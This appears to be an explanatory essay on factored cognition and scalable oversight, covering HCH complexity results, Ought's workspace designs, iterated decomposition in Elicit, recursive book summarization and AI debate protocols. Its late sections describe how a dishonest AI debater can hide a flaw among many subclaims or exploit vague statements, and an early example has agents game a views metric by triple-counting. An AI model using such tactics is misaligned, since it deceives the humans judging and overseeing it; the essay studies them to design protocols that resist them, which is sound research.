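Asking the questions one at a time can still save work. If the worker in the example starts with x = 1 and gets back "true", she has her answer and can skip the branch for x = 0. If she sends out both questions in advance, other workers have to do the unnecessary branch too. Ought mentions delaying subtasks until someone needs them as a way to reduce human effort.

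Irving and colleagues stress that these results are only analogies and that they don't expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. The tree for a formula with 50 variables has more than 10¹⁵ questions at the bottom, and the argument assumes a correct answer to each. Debate doesn't visit them all, because the debaters follow a single path through the tree. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) finds that a judge can decide any problem in PSPACE by consulting the debate transcript a number of times that grows only with the logarithm of the question's length.

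Irving and colleagues also describe a way to shorten arguments that seem to require one step after another, which is to state the result of the first half and then examine either half separately. Applied to σ¹³(1), someone first claims that the intermediate elements are 3 and 8 and that the answer is 5. Three workers can then check σ⁶(1) = 3, σ⁶(3) = 8 and σ(8) = 5 at the same time, from a plain list. However long the chain, the only wait is between the claims and the checks. But someone must be able to supply the right intermediate results. In a debate, a strong debater supplies them and the opponent picks which half to dispute, while in amplification the current X would have to supply them.

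The PSPACE result depends on the limit to polynomial depth. *Weak HCH accesses EXP* shows that without this limit, trees whose workers exchange ordinary text can solve every problem in EXP, the class of problems a computer can solve in exponential time. In the proof, workers simulate a computer step by step. To find the symbol in one cell of its memory after i steps, a worker asks for the computer's state at step i − 1. From that she works out whether the reading head moved left, moved right or stayed still, which tells her which cell to ask about next.

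Her second question depends on the first answer, but it has only three possible versions, so she could ask a fixed list of four questions instead. Each question stays short because even a huge step number has few digits, but the chain of questions can be exponentially long. The increase in power from PSPACE to EXP therefore comes from extra depth and doesn't require choosing questions sequentially within a node. According to the same post, a version of HCH with pointers to text of any length can solve every decidable problem.

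### When there is only one layer

Because these results allow so much depth, they reveal little about a single round of training, in which H questions the current X and X answers each question in one call. Complexity theorists have studied a comparable set-up, in which a polynomial-time algorithm can question an *oracle*, an imaginary device that answers one kind of question correctly in a single step. They compare asking questions in parallel with asking them in sequence. The usual oracle answers questions in NP, the class of problems for which every "yes" has a proof that is quick to check. A standard example is SAT, the problem of deciding whether a Boolean formula is *satisfiable*, meaning that some setting of its variables makes it true.

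For problems with a yes/no answer, the count from the plain list is exact. Chang and Squire, in *Bounded Query Functions with Limited Output Bits*, cite the result that, for any fixed k, k sequential questions to SAT can decide the same problems as 2ᵏ − 1 parallel ones. The parallel questions can match the sequential ones because the list can cover every possible path. The converse is more surprising, since it means that ten sequential questions can decide any problem that 1,023 parallel ones can.

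The idea is close to binary search. "Are at least 512 of these 1,023 formulas satisfiable?" is a single NP question, because satisfying assignments for 512 of the formulas would prove a yes. Ten questions of this form are enough to find the exact number of satisfiable formulas. One more question then settles the original yes/no problem, though a finer version of the argument avoids it.

When the required output is longer than one bit, a plain list of questions can do more than the sequence it replaces. Suppose the task is to report which of three formulas are satisfiable. Three parallel questions are enough. Two yes/no questions in sequence can lead to only four outcomes, but there are eight possible reports, and two sequential questions can't solve the task in general unless P = NP, meaning that problems whose solutions are quick to check are also quick to solve. Chang and Squire prove a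 similar gap for a task with only two bits of output, assuming that a standard hierarchy of complexity classes doesn't collapse. A worker who writes a long open-ended reply may therefore benefit from answers that a sequential worker would never have requested.

These comparisons allow many more parallel questions than sequential ones. When both sides get a polynomial number, nobody has shown whether sequential questions can solve more problems. *Six Hypotheses in Search of a Theorem* (Buhrman, Fortnow and Torenvliet, 1997) reports that a polynomial number of parallel questions can solve only the yes/no problems that about log n sequential ones can. A proof that a polynomial number of sequential questions can solve more would also prove that P and NP differ, because if they were equal, an algorithm could answer the questions quickly itself and would not need the oracle in either case.

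The difficulty is easiest to see when the task is to find values that make a formula true, such as "exactly one of x and y is true". A worker with a plain list might ask whether the formula can be true when x is true, and whether it can be true when y is true. The correct answer to both questions is "yes", but if she combines the answers and makes both x and y true, the formula is false. A sequential worker who has already chosen to make x true next asks whether y can also be true, learns that it can't, and makes y false, which solves the task.

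The problem arises because the formula has two solutions and each answer refers to a different one. If a formula has exactly one solution, asking about each variable separately gives the right values, which Buhrman and colleagues use in one of their proofs. For formulas in general, *Functions Computable with Nonadaptive Queries to NP* notes that the known algorithms all make their queries in sequence, but that there was no evidence that a cleverly chosen list of parallel queries couldn't work.

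Ordinary subquestions can go wrong in the same way. If one copy of X proposes a route for a transit line and another proposes sites for the stations, each proposal may be sound but the stations may not be on the route. Asking for the stations after the route is known avoids this. So does using a placeholder for the route, because the worker can foresee that the stations have to fit it. If she doesn't foresee this, a hand-over could still help, but within a single round of training it goes to the current X, which has to resolve the conflict in one call.

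## Changing a breakdown that is already under way

Suppose one worker has proposed a route for a transit line, another has proposed station sites, and the worker above them sees that the sites are not on the route. In an append-only workspace, she can only add another question, such as a request for new sites along the route, and the unusable proposals stay in the workspace. In its taxonomy of amplification mechanisms, Ought describes several ways to return to work already in the tree. A worker may be able to write to an earlier helper again, overwrite part of a workspace, reopen a workspace that has already replied, or inspect the whole tree.

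An advantage of append-only workspaces is that each worker's job is easy to state. Ought says a worker should return whatever is most helpful to the agent that asked her. If she could also alter data that workers elsewhere in the tree were using, she would have to consider how each of them relied on it, even though she can't see any of them.

### Writing to the same helper again

In the basic scheme, a worker cannot ask a helper anything more once the helper has replied. The worker with the question about creatine, for example, has just read that the evidence on cognition is mixed and wants to know whom the studies tested. She can ask a new helper, who will have to find the studies again, but asking the helper who already has them would be quicker.

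Ought makes this possible by letting a worker create a helper before sending her a message. The worker starts with a pointer, @1, to a helper who hasn't seen anything yet. In Ought's example, the worker asks @1 for the size of a football field and gets back 4,351 square metres, along with a new pointer, @2, to the helper after that exchange. The worker then asks @2, "What about a soccer field?", which makes sense only to someone who has seen the earlier question. The reply is 7,140 square metres, with another pointer, @3.

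The three pointers refer to three unchanging versions of one helper. If the reply about soccer is no use, the worker can go back to @2 and ask something else, and the helper will have no record of the failed attempt. She can therefore restart from any earlier point, but she can't change what a helper has already told her. She can also mention helpers in her messages, for instance by asking @1 to have @2 and @3 debate a question and report their arguments.

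Nobody can save a person's state of mind and return to it later. With human workers, Ought would therefore send each message to someone new and rely on the workspace to bring that person up to date, as it would when workers change while a subanswer is pending. Because the workspace no longer holds just one question and one reply, Ought would have it show a running log of what the helper has observed and done.

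Follow-up messages come from Christiano's proposal for "Strong HCH". Zhu (2018) describes it in *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, in an account Christiano endorsed as a reasonable representation of his views. In weak HCH, people can only ask, answer and split questions. In strong HCH, they can also communicate directly with one another and read and write a shared external memory. According to Zhu, most people mean the weak version when they write "HCH", but by 2018 Christiano meant the strong one.

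Zhu considers how an HCH tree of people who don't know calculus could work out how to build a rocket. This would be hard for weak HCH because it takes a lot of accumulated knowledge. In strong HCH, the knowledge could build up in the shared memory while each person did a small job, like ants in a colony, though Zhu admits to some confusion about the details. If everyone could overwrite that memory, workers could again alter data that others rely on. Ought's design avoids this because a worker who adds something makes a new version and passes on a pointer to it.

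Follow-up messages also let a worker avoid splitting the question. She could keep writing to one capable helper until the problem was solved, and the tree would become one long conversation. If that helper is a trained model that already knows more than she does, it is unclear what she contributes.

### Overwriting part of a workspace

Ought illustrates edits with the question of how many US dimes would fill a bathtub. The workspace consists of named *registers*, each holding one action and its result. When the worker takes a new action, she also chooses the register where the result will go:

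```
How many US dimes would it take to fill a bathtub?   (#1)

Before
  A   What is the volume of a US dime?            0.34 cubic cm
  B   What are a few ways to approach #1?         #2, a list of 5 approaches

After
  A   Apply each approach in #2 to #1.            #3, a list of 5 results
  B   What are a few ways to approach #1?         #2, a list of 5 approaches
```

Here the five results replace the volume of a dime, which the worker presumably no longer needs. In an append-only workspace, they would have become a third entry. The worker could remove a wrong answer or an abandoned plan in the same way, leaving the next worker less to read.

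Ought also considers other layouts, such as free text, outlines and computational notebooks. It wants the visible part of any layout to have a fixed size, so that a worker can face only a finite number of situations. Free text would let a worker change anything, but the designers would have to decide how subquestions and their answers fit into it, for example when an answer arrives for a passage that someone has since rewritten.

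When several people share a workspace, an edit can remove information that a later person needs. A single person working on the bathtub from the start would remember that a dime takes up 0.34 cubic centimetres, even after overwriting register A. Her successor sees only the latest version, so she has to ask for the volume again if she wants to check one of the five results. Ought's response is to give each person fifteen minutes to make a single change to a workspace she may never have seen before, instead of trying to imitate one person who takes many actions in that time.

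### Reopening workspaces that have replied

Overwriting helps only until someone sends a reply. The workspace then closes, and the worker who asked the question has to use the reply as it stands. Ought points out that this demands a lot of people. If the worker at the top chooses a bad breakdown, the final answer will be wrong. A bad reply further down can also make it wrong unless the people who use that reply are careful.

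One of the simplest mechanisms in the taxonomy is more forgiving. It has no subquestions, only a series of workers who each take over the previous worker's answer. With three workers, it looks like this:

f(x, 3) = H(x, 0, H(x, 1, H(x, 2, "init")))

The expression works from the inside out. The innermost worker sees the problem x, an empty starting answer, and the number of calls remaining, which is 2. She writes a partial answer for the next worker, who can build on it or replace it. The last worker returns the result.

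*Persistence* gives every workspace in a tree this treatment. No workspace ever closes. A new one might begin with the reply "I don't know", and the system keeps showing it to workers, each of whom makes one small improvement or passes. Three rules connect the workspaces:

- If a worker adds a subquestion, the system creates a workspace for it.
- If she changes the reply, the system marks the parent workspace as *stale*, which means that somebody needs to edit it again.
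- If she changes the wording of a subquestion, the system marks the workspace for that subquestion as stale.

### A correction travelling through the tree

To see these rules at work, take the multiplication again and suppose that one worker swapped two digits. The right answer to 3 × 5019 is 15,057, but she wrote 15,507:

```
What is 351 × 5019?                        1,806,669
 ├─ What is 300 × 5019?                    1,550,700
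 │   └─ What is 3 × 5019?                     15,507
 ├─ What is 50 × 5019?                       250,950
 └─ What is 1,550,700 + 250,950 + 5019?    1,806,669
```

With closed workspaces, the mistake would be permanent. In a persistent tree, the system eventually shows "What is 3 × 5019?" to another worker, who notices that the reply is wrong. Her correction starts a series of edits, each by a different person:

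| Edit | Workspace | What the worker changes | What becomes stale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 5019 | The reply, to 15,057 | 300 × 5019 |
| 2 | 300 × 5019 | The reply, to 1,505,700 | 351 × 5019 |
| 3 | 351 × 5019 | The last subquestion, which now starts with 1,505,700 | The addition |
| 4 | The addition | The reply, to 1,761,669 | 351 × 5019 |
| 5 | 351 × 5019 | The reply, to 1,761,669 | Nothing, because it has no parent |

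The correction moves up two levels, down one and up again. It has to go down because the addition was correct for the question as written, and only the worker at the top could see that the question contained an outdated number. The calculation 50 × 5019 doesn't depend on the mistake, so nobody has to reopen it. But until the fifth edit, the answer at the top is still 1,806,669.

A correction stops spreading upward once it no longer changes a worker's answer. If the question at the top had been whether 351 × 5019 is more than a million, the worker there would have read the new subanswer and kept her "yes", so nothing above her would have changed.

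Mistakes in the breakdown itself are harder to find. Suppose the worker at the top had left out the last 5019 in the addition. All the other workspaces would still contain correct replies to their questions, so only someone looking at the top workspace could notice the omission.

The same markers can handle new information from outside the tree. Ought considers a system that talks with a user, where every new message changes the situation. The system could answer the question "what message should we send next?" from scratch each time, with a pointer to the latest transcript. In a persistent tree, it could mark as stale only the workspaces that depend on the new message and reuse the rest. If a user planning a transit line cut the budget in half, workers would have to revisit the costs but could keep the passenger forecasts.

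### Choosing the next edit and paying for it

In the ordinary recursive scheme, exactly one workspace is waiting for an action at any time. In a persistent tree, workers can edit any workspace, but each worker sees only one, so an algorithm has to choose which workspace to work on next. Ought thinks that cycling through all the workspaces may be good enough in theory, if the aim is only to reach good answers eventually. In practice, the order could greatly affect the number of calls.

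The multiplication shows how much the order of visits can matter, even with five workspaces. Suppose that workers trust the subanswers they see and fix everything they can. If the system visits the workspaces from top to bottom, the correction takes sixteen visits, because a new reply moves up only one level per round. If it visits them from bottom to top, the correction takes ten. If it goes straight to 3 × 5019 and then follows the stale markers, the correction takes five. But the markers show only where a known change has consequences, so the system also has to send workers to check other workspaces for unnoticed mistakes.

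Budgets are another difficulty. In the ordinary scheme, each workspace has a budget of calls to human workers. When a worker asks a subquestion, she sets the most calls it may use, and the system later deducts the number it used. If she has 100 calls and allows up to 40 for a subquestion that uses 25, she has 75 left. This accounting requires the subquestion to finish, which never happens in a persistent tree.

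Ought's best guess is that a subquestion should start with a small share of its parent's budget, which the parent can increase later. An increase would mark the workspace as stale so that somebody uses the extra calls, and a workspace could return whatever it didn't need. It remains unclear whose budget should cover the further edits that a correction causes. In the example, one new digit order at the bottom led to four further edits, two of them at the top, where earlier workers might already have used the whole budget.

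It is also unclear whether persistence makes answers more reliable. The more calls a system makes, the more likely at least one is to go wrong. If each call is right 99 per cent of the time and errors are independent, the chance that a hundred calls are all right is about 37 per cent. Persistence lets later workers try to repair such mistakes, but each repair is another call that can go wrong.

A simple model shows what the outcome depends on. Suppose a worker who visits a wrong reply fixes it with probability p, and one who visits a right reply spoils it with probability q. After many visits, the share of right replies settles at the level r where repairs and new mistakes balance:

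r = p / (p + q)

If workers fix half of the wrong replies they see and spoil one right reply in ten, r is about 83 per cent, whatever the quality of the original replies. If the first workers were right 90 per cent of the time, this editing makes the tree worse. If workers spoil only one right reply in a hundred, r rises to 98 per cent. Telling workers to pass when in doubt may therefore help more than making them better at spotting mistakes.

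The usual way to improve reliability is to combine several attempts at the same question. Zhu describes this as one of the techniques Christiano considers important for keeping an amplified system aligned, and gives the example of agents that are right 80 per cent of the time. If their errors were independent, a majority vote among three such agents would be right about 90 per cent of the time. Ought suspects that repeatedly improving a persistent tree does something related, but leaves open whether the relation can be made precise.

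### Asking questions about the whole tree

Some failures don't come from a mistake in any one workspace, so someone who sees only one workspace has no obvious reason to object. In an example from Zhu, an operator wants to increase YouTube's revenue. One group of agents proposes increasing views as a subgoal. Another group pursues that subgoal competently without understanding its purpose, for example by counting every view three times.

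Ought's mechanism for such cases is *reflection*. A worker gives the command "reflect" and receives a pointer, #1, to the whole tree of workspaces. The tree is far too big for her to read, but she can ask subquestions about it, such as how much of the budget went to each kind of operation, or whether any part of the computation searched through more than a million possibilities. In the YouTube case, she could ask whether the method of counting views still measures anything that affects revenue.

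If the tree includes the workspaces above a worker as well as those below, reflection can also replace some messages to the person who asked her the question. A worker reporting the size of a football field might not know which unit to use. Instead of sending a clarifying question upwards, she could ask a helper to look at #1 and say which unit would be most useful there. In Ought's example, the answer is square metres.

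Reflection can help a worker discover that something in the tree is wrong, but she still needs edits or persistence to fix it. The deeper problem, according to Ought, is that her helpers see only small pieces of #1, so understanding the tree may be as hard as the kind of problem the tree was supposed to solve. A system that could reason well about large computations could use that ability to repair its own, but it might need those repairs before it could reason that well.

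A programmer can often debug ordinary software by starting from a result that looks wrong and tracing it back one step at a time, but she has to be able to tell at each step whether a result makes sense. In a talk, Ought (2018) discussed language understanding as a task where this may not be possible. To handle languages that none of the human workers know, the system would have to build up the meaning of a sentence from very many small steps that make little use of the workers' own sense of language. A worker who inspected those steps could not judge a translation by whether it sounded wrong.

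Ought implemented part of this design in Patchwork, a command-line program for recursive question answering that appeared in 2018. Patchwork has pointers and a weak form of reflection. Workers can pass trees of workspaces around and inspect them, but they can't always recover what earlier workers did. The record doesn't show which pointers someone opened, so a person who finds a wrong summary can't tell whether its author misunderstood the text or never looked at it. Ought doesn't list follow-up messages, edits or persistence among Patchwork's mechanisms. Ought also built Mosaic, a web app for recursive question answering with pointers.

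Patchwork also saves workers' actions for reuse, which makes mistakes harder to correct. A worker who doubts that 3 × 5019 is 15,507 might ask the question again to get a second opinion, but the program would return the saved answer. She would have to word the question differently to reach another person. If a designer combined saved actions with persistence, correcting a mistake in one tree would also require replacing the saved copy, or the mistake would return in the next tree that contained the same question.

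### Making the breakdown an answer

So far, a worker has had to notice a bad breakdown and change it herself. She can also ask the system for the breakdown, using the pair of questions that Ought suggests:

```
How many US dimes would it take to fill a bathtub?    (#1)
 ├─ What approach should we take to #1?               #2
 └─ What is the result of executing approach #2?      #3
```

With a small budget, #2 might be to divide the volume of the bathtub by the volume of a dime. With a larger budget, the helpers might compare several approaches, realise that loose coins leave gaps, and add a step to estimate the fraction of the space that dimes fill. The top-level worker could write both questions in advance because she sees #2 only as a placeholder. This pattern lets the real breakdown vary even when the rules require a one-piece decomposition in an append-only workspace.

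Because the approach is an answer, anything that improves answers can improve it. In a persistent tree, somebody could replace #2 long after the first attempt, and the stale markers would lead other workers to redo #3. A worker could also ask how best to look for an approach to #1, which Ought calls going meta twice. For mathematics, Zhu suggests splitting a problem into thinking of possible angles of attack and trying each one. Thinking of angles can start with the smaller task of looking at the problem's features and checking whether anything similar has a known solution.

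Ought thinks factored cognition needs this kind of reasoning to compete with other systematic ways of solving problems. Workers with a few minutes each can't always think of a good breakdown directly, so they have to use the system to find out which breakdowns would work.

*Meta-execution*, another of Christiano's proposals, goes further and puts every single action up for discussion. Write M(H) for a mechanism, such as a tree of workspaces, in which the person H chooses each action. Meta-execution replaces H with a second copy of the mechanism:

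M(H) becomes M(M(H))

Whenever the outer tree needs an action, the inner tree receives the question "What action should we take in context #1?", where #1 is the workspace in the outer tree. Several people then jointly decide what one person would otherwise have decided alone. If the outer tree takes a hundred actions and the inner tree needs a hundred calls to choose each one, the system makes 10,000 calls to H.

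The people in the inner tree don't have to see the outer workspace directly. In an illustration by Ought, #1 is a question that they see only as two pointers, #2 for its first word and #3 for the rest. #2 contains two more pointers, one to the word's first letter, R, and one to its other letters. A worker opens only the parts she needs. If she never opens #3, the system can reuse her action for every question that starts with the same word. This may also improve safety, because the inner tree may be able to analyse a text in pieces when reading all of it would cause a person to malfunction.

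The two methods differ in how much of the breakdown the system itself determines. In the two-question pattern, helpers supply a plan and other workers use their own judgment to carry it out. In meta-execution, the inner tree computes the decomposition rule for the outer tree, so the rule can become more sophisticated as the inner tree gets more budget, even if every person involved keeps the same simple habits. But the inner tree's actions still come from H. Ought describes meta-execution as a way for the group to understand a computation in advance through careful planning, whereas reflection examines it afterwards.

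### Rewriting the breakdown between runs

A breakdown can also change after the whole computation has finished, if somebody studies the record and rewrites the procedure for next time. Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023), in *Iterated Decomposition*, describe this way of working, which they used to improve Elicit, Ought's research assistant for academic papers. Despite the similar name, iterated decomposition is a method for developing programs that call a language model, and has no distillation step. A developer goes through the following steps:

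1. Write a minimal breakdown, such as finding the most relevant paragraph of a paper and then answering from it.
2. Run it on a set of papers for which the right answers are known.
3. Score the results.
4. For each failure, look through the record to find the step that went wrong.
5. Improve that step, by splitting it further or changing its prompt, and repeat from step 2.

To help with the fourth step, Reppert and colleagues built the Interactive Composition Explorer (ICE), which records the inputs and outputs of every step in a program and displays them as a tree. A run can involve thousands of model calls, and the developer can open any of them to see the exact prompt. This gives her roughly the same view of the computation that reflection is meant to give a worker inside the tree.

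The developer's change affects every paper the program reads from then on, whereas an edit in a persistent tree repairs one answer to one question. She also has the right answers to compare with, which an overseer of questions beyond human scale would lack. Reppert and colleagues always had them, so they knew which runs had failed before they looked for the reason.

In the first case study, the program had to decide whether a medical trial used a placebo and, if so, describe it. The existing version in Elicit passed only the top-ranked paragraph to the language model. It got 71 per cent of 48 decisions right, and 25 per cent of 20 descriptions. In all fourteen wrong decisions, the program missed a placebo, and in ten of them the chosen paragraph contained no evidence of one. The developers therefore had the new version query the language model about each paragraph separately and combine the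 answers. In parallel, it listed the trial's groups and checked whether any looked like a placebo group.

Accuracy on the decisions rose to 98 per cent, and the record showed that nearly all of the gain came from the questions about paragraphs. The branch about groups never gave a clear yes, because it kept returning the answer that participants might have known which group they were in. For the descriptions, the developers had the program answer from several relevant paragraphs at once, which raised the number of papers it described correctly from five to thirteen, or 65 per cent. A simple search for words such as "placebo" and "open-label" got 94 per cent of the decisions right but only 10 per cent of the descriptions, so the descriptions are better evidence that the new breakdown was worth its extra steps.

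The second case study asked for the experiments in each paper, the groups (or "arms") in each experiment, and how well participants in each arm kept to the treatment (adherence). In the original version, 80 per cent of the errors on adherence were claims that the paper didn't mention it when it did. In all 51 of those cases, the selected paragraph didn't mention it. When the developers supplied the right passages by hand and left the answering step unchanged, accuracy rose from 53 to 77 per cent, so they worked on selection first.

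Their new selection step used the model's own uncertainty. For each paragraph, it measured how unlikely the model found the sentence "The answer to the question is not mentioned in the excerpt", and it kept the paragraphs where that sentence was least likely. The developers then tried further changes on top of this one, with mixed results:

| Version | Experiments | Arms | Adherence |
|---|---|---|---|
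| Original | 40% | 55% | 53% |
| New selection | 55% | 78% | 61% |
| New selection, then a step to discard paragraphs that aren't needed | 60% | 70% | 54% |
| New selection, with automatically chosen examples in the answering prompt | 70% | 86% | 70% |

The discarding step seemed sensible because it processed all the selected paragraphs together and could drop redundant ones. It helped slightly with experiments but undid most of the progress on adherence. The developers could reject it because they had scores for the complete program, which a worker editing one node of a persistent tree would not have.

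In the third case study, Reppert and colleagues tested whether the breakdown for medical trials would carry over to another field. They used QASPER, a set of questions about papers on natural language processing, and accuracy rose from 38 to 69 per cent.

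## Schemes that settle the breakdown before solving starts

When OpenAI applied amplification to summarising whole novels, it used a program to divide the text by length. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) describes the method as a form of iterated amplification, except that it assumes a fixed decomposition and starts training at the bottom of the tree. The fixed decomposition made human feedback cheap to collect. Some forms of debate also require one side to state all its subclaims before the other responds, but this is to stop either side from adjusting its story to the other's moves.

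### Cutting a novel by length

The program splits a book into passages of about 600 *tokens*, the word fragments that a language model reads. A model summarises each passage, then summarises groups of those summaries, and continues until only one summary is left. For a novel of typical length, the tree looks roughly like this:

```
Input                             Tasks        Longest summary
The whole book                    1            384 tokens
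 └─ Groups of up to 8 summaries   about 3      384 tokens
     └─ Groups of 10 to 13        about 20     192 tokens
         └─ Passages of text      about 200    128 tokens
```

The program cuts at chapter boundaries and blank lines where it can, but a random number also affects where the cuts fall. Wu and colleagues found that moving the cuts changed a book's summary significantly, even when the model involved no randomness.

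A passage from the middle of a novel makes little sense alone, so the model also gets as many summaries of the preceding text as it can fit. To summarise pages 5 and 6, for example, it reads those pages and the last part of the summaries of pages 1 to 4. The whole breakdown is still set before solving starts, with placeholders for the earlier summaries, and nothing in those summaries can add a task or change where the text is divided.

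Wu and colleagues also describe a general, sequential version of the procedure, in which a model could learn to decide what to ask next. For books, a few lines of ordinary code make that decision, so the model only has to learn to summarise.

### Labels in minutes instead of hours

Reading a whole book took a labeller more than twelve hours, and writing a summary took another hour. When the book was split into a tree of smaller tasks, a labeller could read a passage in about two and a half minutes and summarize it in four, or compare two of the model's summaries in a minute and a half. Wu and colleagues estimate that in the time needed for 100,000 labels on parts of books, labellers could have covered at most 2,000 whole books.

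A GPT-3 model first learned to imitate summaries written by labellers. Labellers then compared pairs of the model's summaries, a second model learned to predict their preferences, and reinforcement learning trained the first model to write summaries that the second predicted labellers would prefer. Because every task had the same format, one model could do them all. A model trained only on the first group of passages in each book and the summary combining them did about as well on whole books as one trained on the full tree.

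Labellers judged whether a summary covered the important points, was accurate and made sense on its own. Higher in the tree, they also looked for larger themes instead of a list of events. But they compared each summary only with the model's input for that task, and above the lowest level that input consisted of other summaries. A summary that repeated a mistake from one of them would still count as accurate.

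For the final test, Wu and colleagues used the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads. Two labellers read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the model's summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. More than 5 per cent of the best model's summaries got a 6, and more than 15 per cent got a 5. Some human summaries got the same scores, but on average the human summaries were significantly better. Scores for whole books were also lower than those for any of the separate tasks, as one would expect if mistakes build up as summaries are combined.

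### What the fixed tree loses

In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks a character for "their hand". The rest of the chapter makes clear that this is an invitation to dance, but the model had only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. Wu and colleagues expect similar problems with mystery novels, where the importance of a detail may become clear only much later.

Suppose a passage near the beginning mentions that the gardener is wearing gloves, and its summary leaves this out. By the time a passage near the end reveals why the gloves matter, the earlier summary is already finished. Someone could reopen it in a persistent tree of the kind Ought sketched, but the book tree has no step for this. Training doesn't correct the omission either, because it rewards each task separately and so doesn't penalize a passage summary for weakening the summary of the book.

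Wu and colleagues think that a learned way of splitting the book might help with some of these problems, but not all. A growing resentment between two characters may show only in small remarks across many chapters. If each remark is too minor for its chapter's summary, the resentment is left out of the final summary, although it may be one of the most important things in the book. The model's summaries also tended to read like lists of events.

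Another remedy would have kept the tree but let labellers look at the original text when the summaries they had were confusing or contradictory. Wu and colleagues liked this idea but didn't try it, partly because their models could read only 2,048 tokens at a time. Language models now accept far longer texts, so books no longer have to be split up for the model as they did in 2021. But a person who wants to check a summary against the whole book still has to spend twelve hours reading it.

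### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

One side in a debate may benefit from a bad split, whereas no one in the book project did. A debater states subclaims that together imply its answer. The debate then moves to whichever subclaim the opponent disputes, and this repeats until a claim is simple enough for a human to judge. A dishonest debater can choose subclaims that hide the mistake in its argument.

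Suppose a debater claims that 8,633 is prime. A number that isn't prime always has a divisor no larger than its square root, which here is just under 93, so four subclaims cover every possibility:

```
8,633 is prime.                          false
 ├─ It has no divisor from 2 to 23.      true
 ├─ It has no divisor from 24 to 46.     true
 ├─ It has no divisor from 47 to 69.     true
 └─ It has no divisor from 70 to 92.     false (89 × 97 = 8,633)
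```

With a number this small, the opponent can find 89 and dispute the last subclaim. But a quick test can show that a number hundreds of digits long is not prime even when no known method can find its factors in a reasonable time. Both debaters then know that one of the subclaims is false, but neither knows which. If the opponent disputes a true one, the debate ends at a true statement and the dishonest debater wins.

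This is the *obfuscated arguments problem*. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports that it came up when people debated physics questions in front of human judges. The prime number example only illustrates the problem, since an honest debater could explain to the judge that finding factors is much harder than testing for primality. The physics arguments had no such obvious weakness.

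A debater can also use a general method to defend a false statement F. The debater picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, and claims both "A" and "if A, then F". The second claim is false if A is true, and the first is false otherwise. The debater can then defend each claim with two more in a similar way. After ten levels, there are 1,024 claims and exactly one is false, so a judge who checks one at random will find the flaw less than once in a thousand debates.

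The judge can't distrust arguments just because they are long, since honest ones can be long too. Barnes and Christiano describe an honest physics argument that had about thirty claims, with less than half of it written out. The judge often needed to be at least 99 per cent confident in a claim to favour the honest side. They conclude that such a debate can be trusted only if the argument is small enough for a random search to find a flaw, or robust enough to survive a few flaws. The PSPACE result for debate gave a stronger guarantee because it assumed debaters with unlimited computing power.

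Barnes adds in a comment that amplification has the same problem whenever a breakdown includes questions the model can't answer. An overseer can't always tell such a breakdown from a good one without expanding the whole tree.

### Making debaters commit

Barnes and Christiano did find a remedy for a different trick, making a vague statement and deciding later what it meant. A debater might say that a transit line will be cheap, then argue in one branch of the debate that it is cheap to build and in another that it is cheap to run. Their rules require saving a copy of the debater when it makes a statement. The opponent can question that copy later, and because the copy has no information about which branch the debate has taken, it can't adapt its answer. The debater has to settle the details in advance or risk contradicting itself.

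People can't be copied, so the human experiments needed substitutes. One was to bring in a teammate who had seen the debate only up to the disputed statement. The other was a form of revision in which an opponent surprised by an explanation could go back to where the term first appeared and change any answers or choices made since then. This worked only if both sides played in good faith, because otherwise they might have to go back an impractical number of times.

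Neither substitute helps against obfuscated arguments. A debater can commit to every detail of an argument without knowing where its flaw is.

One could also require the debaters to write out their whole arguments at the start. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) gives rules under which an honest debater can always win with a manageable amount of computation, but the debaters have to write out the full argument in a form that people can judge. Writing it out may be impossible even for a model that reached its answer quickly. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains that the version people can follow may be far longer than the model's own computation.

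### The order of moves in prover–estimator debate

*Prover–estimator debate* follows a single path through the argument, as ordinary debate does, but no longer requires anyone to locate the flaw. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give one model, the prover, the job of answering the question and breaking it down. The other model, the estimator, only says how likely each subclaim is to be true. In the revised version of July 2026, the prover first answers the question with yes or no, and the estimator states the probability that the right answer is yes. Each round then goes as follows:

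1. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too low, about right or too high.
2. The prover states all the subclaims for this round together.
3. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. The protocol draws one combination using those probabilities and works out what it implies for the current claim. The prover gains if the result differs from the estimator's earlier probability in the direction the prover named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
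5. The prover picks one subclaim, which becomes the current claim for the next round.

In the last round, human judgment of the claim replaces steps 2 to 5. Whatever the prover gains, the estimator loses.

The prover therefore commits to one layer of the breakdown at a time:

| Choice | When it is final | What it can depend on |
|---|---|---|
| The number of rounds and the rule for combining answers | Before the debate | The kind of problem |
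| The subclaims in a round | Before the estimator responds to them | All earlier rounds |
| The estimator's probabilities | Before the prover picks a subclaim | The subclaims in this round and all earlier rounds |
| The subclaim to pursue | At the end of the round | The new probabilities |
| The subclaims under it | In the next round | Everything so far |

The prover can't withdraw or reword a subclaim after seeing the probabilities, but it can wait for them before deciding how to split the next claim. At the lowest level, the prover has to supply the evidence itself, and it must produce each piece without seeing the rest of the debate. This stops it from changing the evidence to suit the branch, which is also the purpose of questioning a saved copy.

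Changing the order would damage the incentives. If the estimator could wait until the prover had picked a subclaim, it could give an accurate probability for that one and hide its errors in the others, which nobody would examine. If the prover could replace subclaims after seeing the probabilities, the estimator would be judged on probabilities it had given to different claims. Wu and colleagues, by contrast, could have let a model move the cuts as it read without giving any participant a way to cheat, though they would have had to train it to do so and might have lost the convenience of a single kind of task.

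### Why honesty pays

In the example with the long number, the quick test shows that the number isn't prime, so the estimator gives the main claim a probability of zero. The test doesn't show which of the four ranges contains the smallest factor, so the estimator can treat exactly one subclaim as false, with each equally likely to be the false one. Each subclaim then has a 75 per cent probability of being true, but the probability that all four are true is zero, which agrees with the estimate for the main claim. The estimator has to give probabilities for combinations of subclaims because four independent subclaims at 75 per cent would all be true about 32 per cent of the time.

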